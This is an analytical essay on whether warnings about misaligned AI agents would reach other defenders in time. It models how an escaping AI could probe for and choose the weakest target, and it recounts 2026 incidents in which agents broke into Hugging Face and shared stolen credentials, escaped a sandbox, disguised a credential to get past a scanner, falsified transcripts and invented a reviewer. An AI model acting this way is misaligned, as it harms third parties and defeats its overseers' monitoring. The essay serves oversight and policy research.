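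The known cases also come from organisations that keep transcripts of what their models do and can afford to search them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company has a legal duty to report an incident only once it knows about it, and that finding out is expensive. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware may keep no transcripts, so the absence of such cases from the table is weak evidence that they don't happen.

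Most of these agents were also easier to catch than a misaligned AI would be. OpenAI's agents put an abbreviation of the company's name on their packages and accounts. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions in the four incidents at Irregular, although the agent in AISI's test did try to talk its way out. An AI trying to gain power would have good reason to leave no name and to avoid using the same methods against two victims. Without the matching methods, the Nightingale Collective would have had little besides the three-letter abbreviation to connect RubyGems with OpenAI, and even with them the attribution took four months.

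## Checking whether an AI can find and reach the weakest target

With a perfect alarm, the AI had a 30% chance of succeeding against the five imaginary defenders, but only because it knew which defender was laxest and attacked that one first. An AI that has to guess has a 10.4% chance under the same alarm. If each warning works half the time, an AI that knows the best order succeeds 34.7% of the time, while one that tries the five in random order succeeds 18.9% of the time. If the defenders share no warnings, the AI can try all five anyway, so its not knowing which is weakest protects people only if a detection in one place can stop it elsewhere.

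### What it costs to look

An AI can find out which defenders are lax by probing, or testing their defences before trying to take anything. Suppose it probes all five defenders, each probe shows exactly how lax that defender is, and each has a 5% chance of setting off the perfect alarm. The AI finishes probing unnoticed 77% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 23%, more than twice what it gets by guessing. Probing stops being worthwhile once each probe has about a 19% chance of setting off the alarm. With the ten extra defenders from the earlier example, the search is riskier and the AI's chance of success falls to 14%, though guessing would then give it only 7%.

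In practice, a probe seldom raises an alert. Servers on the public internet are probed all day, mostly by criminals and researchers, and if a company warned everyone about each probe, people would soon stop reading its warnings. Even a probe that does raise an alert may change nothing. OpenAI's 27 June alert was for agents scanning the company's own research network, and staff let the test continue.

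### Where the AI starts

An AI can't necessarily compare every target before choosing one, because it starts inside one organisation's computers. The targets it can choose from depend on which organisation that is.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of escaping a careful developer before anyone notices. Even if the five outside defenders share nothing, the AI's chance of escaping and then beating at least one of them is 5% × 44.3%, or about 2%. The developer is the only opponent the AI can't choose. Halving the AI's chance of escaping the developer halves the total, while halving its chance of beating the laxest outside defender cuts the total by about a quarter.

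A developer may keep running its model even after catching it, as OpenAI did when it resumed testing in July. An AI that gets ten independent 5% chances to escape will get out about 40% of the time.

Such an AI can also attack only what it can reach. In May, an OpenAI agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to break through the company's package server, which OpenAI describes as one of the only tools the agent had. Nothing suggests that the agent had compared this server with other targets.

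An AI sold to thousands of customers is much better placed to find and reach a weak target, since copies of it already work inside banks and hospitals, often with passwords that staff have given them. Each copy can judge whether anyone checks its work. If every copy tends to misbehave only where nobody is watching, the customers who check least will suffer first, even though no copy has compared customers or contacted another copy.

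But copies can misjudge their surroundings. In Irregular's tests, Claude mistook real companies for simulated ones. A developer can use this by building fake customers that look lax and watching what the model does there. If one real customer complains, the developer can withdraw the model from everyone who uses it through the developer's own service. This is about as close to a shared alarm as anything today, but it doesn't cover customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

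If several developers each have a misaligned AI, one can escape from the weakest developer without any AI having to identify that developer as the weakest. Suppose that in any month a careless developer's AI is ten times as likely to get out as the AI at each of nine careful developers. The careless developer's AI will be the first one out with probability 10/19, or 53%, so nearly half of first escapes would still come from a careful developer. Whichever AI gets out first then has to find out which other developers are lax.

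### What the agents of 2026 went after

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about how AI agents choose targets, if we separate each agent's goal from what it used to reach that goal.

| Place | What the agents used it for | What made it easy to use |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Finding solutions to their test, or details of how it was scored | Users' credentials that had leaked onto the internet |
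| A customer's account at "Organization 1" | Storing stolen material and tools | A leaked credential |
| A customer's tool hosted on Modal | A base for attacking Hugging Face | It had no login |
| German wiki | Exchanging answers | Anyone could edit it, and only one moderator was watching |
| RubyGems | Publishing packages and retrieving files | Anyone could open an account |

The agents attacked Hugging Face for what they thought it held. According to OpenAI, agents in several separate test runs inferred that the site might have models, data or solutions relevant to their tasks. In May, an agent in a different experiment had searched Hugging Face for a missing protein file because it guessed that its exercise came from there. Neither account mentions weak security as a reason. Hugging Face was hardly the weakest target on the internet, since it had several layers of monitoring and threw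 the agents out within two days.

Weakness mattered much more in the choice of route. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked what they gave access to, and posted them on the message board for later agents to use. AI agents can evidently find and use weaknesses, and when they can communicate, only one agent has to find each weakness.

The final target won't necessarily be the weakest defender. These agents were looking for something they expected to find in one particular place, but an AI trying to rent computing power could get it from any provider, and might well pick the laxest. The record also exaggerates the agents' skill at finding weak places, because it mostly lists the places they got into. OpenAI says its agents also made various unsuccessful attempts, but gives few details.

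Human spies have used weak organisations in the same way. The United States spent more than $50 billion on intellectual property for the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the designs. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by the director of the research nonprofit Palisade Research, explains that the project involved many companies. The attackers, who wanted the designs for their value, broke into some of the companies because those were less secure, and used that access to reach others.

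The talk adds that even the best state attackers choose targets with some care. Each time they use a secret software flaw, somebody may notice and fix it, and finding another can cost millions of dollars. An AI that finds flaws cheaply has less reason to hold back. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in a single product within a few weeks.

### Why most weak targets escape human attackers

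If attackers reliably found the weakest target, many internet users would have their accounts hijacked regularly. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) begins with the puzzle of why this doesn't happen. About a fifth of users chose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked each year below 5%.

Their explanation is that criminals follow expected profit. An attacker who tries the same trick on *N* people can expect to make

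(1 − *f*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*(*N*),

where *p* is each person's chance of falling for the trick, *G* is what the attacker would gain from that person, *f* is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the theft, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of trying it on all *N* people.

For example, suppose one person in a thousand uses their dog's name as a password and has also mentioned the dog online. If breaking into that person's account would yield $1,000, the average yield is $1 per person targeted. If finding out each dog's name costs $5, the attack loses money. The attacker can't tell in advance which people would be profitable to attack, so the careless few are protected because most people are careful enough.

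*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* describes a different game, "weakest target", in which the attacker hits whoever is least protected. In Florêncio and Herley's model, even the least protected person can escape.

Their argument rests on a model and some statistics, not on observations of criminals choosing victims. They also exclude attackers who want one particular victim, long-running spying campaigns, and any motive other than money. They agree that an attacker with a single victim in mind will look for that victim's weakest point. All three exclusions may well apply to a misaligned AI.

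*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calculates how hard it is to pick victims from a crowd. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker then needs an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. Signs that reliable are rare. By Herley's figures, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to flag a woman who has breast cancer as one who doesn't.

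Attackers may instead find out which targets are weak by trying them. Ransbotham and Mitra studied attempts to exploit 333 software flaws at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. When a flaw was published immediately, attackers tried it on slightly more firms but made about 3.6% fewer attempts than with other flaws. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attackers were checking many firms for countermeasures and giving up where they found them. The effects are small, and other explanations are possible.

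### When searching costs almost nothing

Herley points out that the economic argument fails if an attack costs nothing or the prize is infinitely valuable, because the need for a profit then restrains nobody and every weakness matters. Herley adds that criminals' costs are never quite zero. For AI agents, they can come close. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, and agents can research a million targets without getting bored. An attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts may have to find a sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest, but an AI that needs only one success in 10,000 can skip that search and try everybody.

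An AI that wants to keep running also has to consider the risk of being detected. Suppose it tries 10,000 defenders once each, and every attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success and a one in 1,000 chance of detection. If the defenders share nothing, it has a 63% chance of at least one success. If they share a perfect alarm, so that the first detection stops all further attempts, its chance is only 9%, because a detection will probably come before a success. A shared alarm can therefore discourage searching even when the computing is free. Herley observes that attacks on millions of people are very visible, but this visibility deters an AI only if somebody who sees the attack can respond.

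A criminal who can easily find weak targets must also turn access to them into money, which Herley calls monetisation. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs an accomplice to send the money on irreversibly, and accomplices are harder to find than passwords. Similarly, an AI that breaks into 10,000 dental practices will get many passwords and appointment books but little computing power.

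*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) argues that attacks requiring effort for each victim are worthwhile only when the value is visible and concentrated in a few victims. The strongest models and the largest data centres fit that description quite well, because a few well-known companies own them. An AI would therefore probably know most of its final targets already, but search widely for other systems it could use to reach them.

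### Whether blocking one target moves the attack to another

If those few companies improved their security, an AI might turn to other targets. Criminologists call this displacement, and the best-known case began when American airports started installing metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, estimated the effects of six policies from quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks between 1968 and 1988, using a method that allowed a change in one kind of attack to affect the others. The detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Stronger embassies led to fewer sieges in the long run, but also to more assassinations. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, add that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings,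 so the switch may have made matters worse.

In *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Bocchino reports that Enders described the effect of the detectors as one-for-one substitution. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates research on crime prevention, reports a similar result from a review of five studies. Tighter airport security led to about six fewer hijackings and seven more attacks of other kinds in each period, with no significant change in the two combined. However, four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are far from being five independent tests.

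Ordinary crime moves to new targets less readily. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations included 574 checks for displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere, or its opposite, in which places outside the project also become safer. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and the opposite in 27%. These figures are only a rough guide, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns, because reviewers recorded whatever was "consistent with" either effect. Evaluators can also miss crime that moved to places they didn't check. But later reviews reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, call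 displacement "far from inevitable", and *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* found that it was uncommon across 43 studies of larger areas.

The difference probably comes from how much the attacker wants a particular result. A group that wants hostages and publicity can get them without hijacking an aeroplane, while a teenager who finds the bicycle shed locked may just go home. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face incident to be highly persistent, and its agents were looking for a new way out within two days of losing the old one, so the terrorism studies seem the better guide to a misaligned AI. The safer surroundings in the crime studies may also depend on offenders not knowing how far a new measure extends, which an AI that can test every target would soon find out.

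Enders concluded that governments should go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits, because losing these hampers every kind of attack. For an AI, the nearest equivalents are computing power and money. But Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that when one country weakens a terrorist group, every other target benefits, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others.

### Learning weak points from attacks

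Defenders often don't know where they are weakest either. Böhme and Moore built their "iterated weakest link" model around this uncertainty. In their main example, a company guards an asset worth $1 million against 25 kinds of attack, each of which would cause it a $25,000 loss. The attacker knows exactly how much each attack costs to carry out and uses the cheapest one that the company hasn't blocked, provided it is profitable. The company has only a rough idea of which attacks are cheap.

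| How unsure the company is | When it buys its defences | Defences it buys at the start | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately | All at the start | 12 | 2.4% |
| Moderately | Some at the start, more after attacks | 9 | 6.1% |
| Very | All at the start | 0 | 100% |
| Very | Some at the start, more after attacks | 7 | 15.7% |

A moderately unsure company that waits suffers more attacks, but it wastes less money on defences it doesn't need. Its return on security spending is 52.8%, compared with 31.2% for a company that buys all its defences at the start. A very unsure company that can only buy defences at the start buys none. So it can be sensible to leave some weak points open until an attacker reveals them.

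It is sensible because each attack costs the company only 2.5% of what it guards. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues assume a much tougher attacker, who knows the defender's whole strategy and need not act rationally. They still find that learning from attacks can work as well as the best advance planning, as long as no single attack is catastrophic. Most of the 2026 incidents met that condition, and companies did learn from them. The theft of a powerful misaligned model's weights might not meet it, because nobody can take the copy back.

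Both models also depend on the defender noticing attacks, and many of the victims in 2026 did not notice them. In Böhme and Moore's model, the company also has time to make repairs between rounds. An AI with hundreds of copies could try all 25 attacks in one afternoon, and would find every weak point before the company had fixed the first.

A defender can still learn from attacks without waiting for a real one by hiring people or using AI agents to break in and report what they find. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has used its own models to search its research systems for flaws.

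## Estimating whether those who are warned will act in time

Finding a flaw or warning about an intruder protects nobody until somebody acts. The calculations so far assumed that defenders act on any warning they receive in time. Real defenders often act late or not at all, and ordinary cybersecurity has fairly good records of this.

### How long ordinary defenders take

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions the company investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days in 2024. For espionage, and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and in the other 14% they heard from the attacker, who often wanted a ransom.

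About a third of these victims therefore learned of the intrusion from another organisation, but they learned late. Intruders had been inside for a median of 25 days when an outsider gave the warning, and nine days when the victim noticed first, according to longform.social. The intrusions that victims miss are probably better hidden, so the 16-day difference doesn't prove that outsiders delayed their warnings by that long. Mandiant's figures also leave out every intrusion that nobody has noticed yet.

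A late warning may be impossible to check. Intrusions using one stealthy tool lasted 393 days on average, but Mandiant notes that firms commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. A firm warned six months after such an intrusion began may no longer be able to tell how the intruder got in or what it took.

Organisations are slow to make repairs even when the warning is very clear. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a free list of software flaws that it knows attackers are using. SecurityWeek reported that, according to Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, organisations fully patched only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for full patching rose from 32 days to 43. The analysis used more than a billion repair records covering four editions of the report, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

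Attackers are much faster. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, gives the average time to exploit a flaw as *minus* seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the fix or the public announcement. That average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could lower it a lot. It is also a mean, while Verizon's 43 days is a median for a different set of flaws, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the gap. Still, the gap is weeks long, and AI may widen it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that AI currently helps attackers more than the people securing software, and may do so for some time.

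Suppose the five imaginary defenders have an alarm that reaches all of them instantly, but each has only a 26% chance of acting on it. Acting makes a defender safe. The AI still starts with the laxest, and its chance of getting at least one asset is

1 − 0.70 × (1 − 0.74 × 0.10) × (1 − 0.74 × 0.05)² × (1 − 0.74 × 0.02) = 40.8%.

With no alarm, the AI's chance of success was 44.3%, and with a perfect one it was 30%. The alarm therefore provides about a quarter of its possible benefit, roughly the same as the share of defenders who act (26%). That figure is the share of flaws patched, used here as a stand-in for the share of firms that respond. It is generous in one way, because a defender who takes 43 days to act would be far too late.

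Sending more warnings may not help. The median organisation had about 50% more of these critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier. IT Brew's *3 stats from Verizon’s DBIR reveal a patching problem* quotes the Verizon report's explanation that there are too many flaws and too little time. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs so large that some programmes for reporting flaws have closed, including the one run by cURL, a widely used software project.

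### Warning services that know different things

Many firms subscribe to threat feeds, which list internet addresses, files and other indicators linked to attacks. If all the feeds contained much the same indicators, one feed would be enough.

Vector Guo Li and colleagues tested this in a 2019 paper, *Reading the Tea Leaves*. They compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious files, some free and some paid, and found that most of what a feed listed usually appeared in no other feed of the same kind. They also checked the feeds that track computers scanning the internet for weaknesses against a "network telescope", a large block of unused addresses where almost all traffic comes from scanners or from mistakes. Even combined, these feeds missed the great majority of the scanners the telescope recorded.

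Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Xander Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators from two leading commercial vendors for 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for a group appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other.

The fish-in-a-lake method would imply, from such a small overlap, that each vendor knew only a few per cent of what these groups were doing. That estimate is probably too low, since two vendors with customers in different countries would see different attacks even if both were good at their work. But the result for customers is similar, because a firm that buys one feed will seldom hear what the other vendor knows.

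Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. Poor coverage bothered them less than one might expect. Their analysts had little time, and they preferred a few reports written and checked by a person over a long, automatically generated list.

In a 2022 follow-up, which was not a replication, Bouwman and others tested whether sharing on a larger scale would do better. During the pandemic more than 4,000 volunteers had joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which published a free list of malicious web domains. Most of the list repeated what the security industry already had. The coalition added far more on threats related to the pandemic, where existing defences already covered only 25.1% of the domains when it listed them, compared with 58.4% for the list as a whole. But few such domains got onto the list. Members' submissions had to pass an automatic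 check against existing security scanners, and many failed it.

A similar check would be a serious problem for warnings about a misaligned AI, because nobody else can confirm the report of the first defender to notice a new kind of intruder. But dropping the check would let in false alarms, and recipients who are already short of time would soon ignore the list.

### WannaCry and SolarWinds

The WannaCry attack is the standard example of people failing to act on a warning. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. On 12 May, 59 days later, WannaCry began spreading through that flaw, locking the files on each computer and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

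Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service's IT body had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April telling hospitals to install the patch. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. None of the 88 trusts inspected before the attack had passed, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether local organisations followed its advice. Hospitals also have reasons to delay patching, since an update can stop medical equipment working, and in March nobody was attacking them yet.

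Something close to a shared alarm slowed WannaCry. The program tried to contact a particular web address before it spread, and stopped if it got a response. On the afternoon of the attack, a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address to study the outbreak, without knowing that this would halt it. New copies that could reach the address then stopped, even on the networks of defenders who had done nothing. An AI's makers might be able to build in something similar, but a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to remove it.

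In the SolarWinds case, people did act on the warning. Russian spies had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks, and nearly 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own network. On 13 December 2020 it published indicators that anyone could search for. That same day CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions by noon on the 14th.

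Several things made this warning easier to act on than the one about the Windows flaw. A customer could find out in minutes whether it had the bad version, and the first step was simply to turn it off. Customers were told that spies might already be inside, and it is harder to put off dealing with that than a repair against a future attack. Federal agencies were also under orders to act.

FireEye gave its warning quickly once it understood what it had found, but this was about nine months after the first bad updates went out. By then the spies had used the updates to get further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, and turning Orion off did not remove the spies. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that one of those agencies, the Justice Department, had seen odd traffic from an Orion server much earlier, in late May 2020, and brought in Mandiant, which FireEye then owned.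 SolarWinds' engineers couldn't find a flaw, the inquiry stalled, and the department went on to buy the software.

### Whether a developer would switch off its own AI

A warned hospital or network manager has to install a patch or unplug a server, but a developer that learns its own model is misaligned may have to give up its most valuable product. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls it plausible that developers would adopt a policy of no longer using a model they had caught trying to escape.

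Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less hopeful in an August 2024 essay, *Would Catching Your AIs Trying to Escape Convince AI Developers to Slow Down or Undeploy?* He imagines a company whose AIs already do nearly all of its research. Staff catch one of them trying to escape, and some want to shut it down. Their colleagues reply that a single incident proves little, because the AI might have been imitating a story from its training data and further tests may not reproduce the behaviour. They add that rivals, perhaps less careful ones, are only months behind and will carry on. Shlegeris thinks the company might well tighten its monitoring and keep using the model.

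The incidents of 2026 are a partial test, because several developers had to decide whether to stop. But none of the AIs involved seems to have been seeking power, and none did nearly all of a company's research.

| When (2026) | What prompted it | What the developer stopped | What went on or came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | An OpenAI model worked around its restrictions during internal use | Staff access to the model | Limited access, with new monitoring |
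| July–August | The Hugging Face intrusion, and signs that a coming model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking | Use of the main research model; some training for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs and customer products |
| September | An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | That training run, for good; other training, testing and tool use of the top models | Work due to resume after a fix and more testing |
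| September | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in OpenAI's alignment tests | Its planned October release | The underlying model, as a base for later versions |
| November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

The first case is closest to Shlegeris's story. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. It was told to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public site. In another task it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose. OpenAI withdrew access, though no outside victim or newspaper had forced it to. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI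 employee who observed that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed the company down. Mowshowitz replied that it was bad news that this counted as good news.

OpenAI then added a monitor that follows a whole session, tested it by replaying the earlier misbehaviour, and gave staff limited access again. This is roughly what Shlegeris predicted, with a real pause before access resumed. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day its investigators matched the stolen Hugging Face credentials. The new safeguards had not helped in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deliberately left them off during its hacking tests.

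After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and shut down the main research model involved. This cost less than withdrawing a product, because the model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that had also taken part in the attack, remained in use. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is a respectable reason to keep selling a model, but Shlegeris expected developers to find arguments of this sort.

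The August pause had more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the intrusion and Astra's hacking ability, but *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's safety policy had already committed it to pausing if a model reached Astra's level of risk. Such a commitment may work better than a debate after an incident, because nobody has to agree on what the incident meant. The response still took substantial resources, including new monitoring that OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

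OpenAI acted more slowly in September than its new 30-minute rule for serious alerts allows. When an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, the run did not stop automatically, and people were unsure whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The company decided never to resume training that model and paused similar work on its other top models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

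Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. The model had failed a test before release, so nobody needed to see an escape to be persuaded. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would keep the same base model for later versions and try to train the behaviour out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

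So Shlegeris was too pessimistic about whether a developer would stop at all, at least while stopping means losing weeks and not the company's whole research effort. The essay was more accurate about ambiguity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This matters because the diagnosis suggests the remedy. A security problem calls for fixing the vulnerability and continuing, which is what OpenAI did when it rebuilt its server in early July. If the model is the problem, repairing the server gives it a new barrier to get around. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, makes this point in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, where she calls it a "losing battle"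 to rely only on stronger test environments when the agents will be much more capable in six months.

### Whether anyone stopped because of a rival's incident

All of OpenAI's pauses followed something it had found in its own models. For one detection to protect everyone, other developers would also have to respond to it, and they have less reason to. They can't inspect the rival's model, they can tell themselves that their own is different, and they gain a competitive advantage if only the rival stops.

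Anthropic had already argued that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the world could end up less safe. It gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that although both companies were slowing some work, "neither is stopping".

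OpenAI paused anyway, which suggests that competition does not always stop a company from pausing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would otherwise have left. Staff can therefore push a company towards pausing as well as away from it. That pressure is likely to be weaker at a company whose models have not recently broken into someone's servers.

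In July, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests while it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. This was the closest thing to a halt caused by a rival. A developer can search old transcripts without slowing work on its next model, and finding nothing would be good publicity. Stopping the tests interrupted some work, but Anthropic kept training and selling its models.

Anthropic announced its larger delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would put off pretraining its next model until January to improve security and alignment. He added that no incident had prompted the decision, though a year of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may still have influenced it. There is no good evidence that any developer has paused training because of what a rival's AI did. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated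 that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

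## Choosing who must warn whom, and how fast

A developer can react only to incidents it hears about, and in 2026 it usually heard about a rival's incident only if the rival chose to publish. Laws and industry groups offer other ways to pass on warnings. A report that goes only to a regulator doesn't help the next defender, so the last column of the table is the one to check first.

| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Do other defenders hear? |
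|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Not directly; the office may tell other parts of government |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, to a new state office | The same | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Not directly; the office may tell other parts of government |
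| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | Not directly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers, to one another | The members' own judgement | None made public | Members only |
| Sector sharing centres | Member firms, to the centre | The members' own judgement | Usually none | Members, and sometimes other centres |
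| Public notices | Anyone, to everyone | The publisher's choice | None | Yes, and so does the intruder |

### What counts as an incident

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. A developer must report tampering with a model's weights, theft of the weights, or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of a powerful model's weights is not reportable under this heading until somebody is hurt, when a warning is of little use. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee shows that this was deliberate, since amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm.

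The fourth kind, which does not require anyone to be harmed, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and a law in Illinois use the same four definitions. Neither the California nor the New York text defines "loss of control".

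A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The site explains that the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation, but the law's exclusion is narrower than that. It applies only to deception, and only in a test designed to bring deception out, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the intrusion arguably meets this part of the definition and that the last part, about catastrophe, is the hardest for it to meet. They wrote in July, before outside investigators found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. That finding strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI.

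The other incidents of 2026 fit even less well. In AISI's tests, an agent invented a reviewer to fool the maintainers of an open-source project, but the law covers only deception of the developer. The RubyGems, Medicare and Philadelphia incidents injured nobody. The nearest match may be the OpenAI model that disguised a credential to get past the company's own security scanner, but OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe more likely.

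These laws also bind only the developers of very large models. A testing contractor, a cloud company or somebody running an open-weight model on rented chips has no duty to report. A victim may report voluntarily through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state may ignore reports from the public, though it must review those from developers.

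California may soon change its reporting rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom asked in September for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting recommendations, published on 16 November, would widen the definition of a reportable incident and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding and need the legislature's approval.

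OpenAI also wants a stronger law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It proposes requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach an outsider's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would improve detection, but it would not by itself ensure that the outsider is warned.

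The European rules come closer to covering what happened. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, adds deadlines that start when the developer learns its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code counts both cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights as breaches. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify, at least for the commercial model that took part. It is less clear whether the code covers a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

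The code also defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI could still shut its agents down in July, though slowly, so a reporting duty based only on that definition would probably not have applied.

### What a deadline would have changed

OpenAI told the public a day after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it would have met every deadline in the table. If the deadlines had instead run from the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff already knew that agents were going beyond what the test allowed, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 30 June, 11 days before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. California's 15 days would have run out on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

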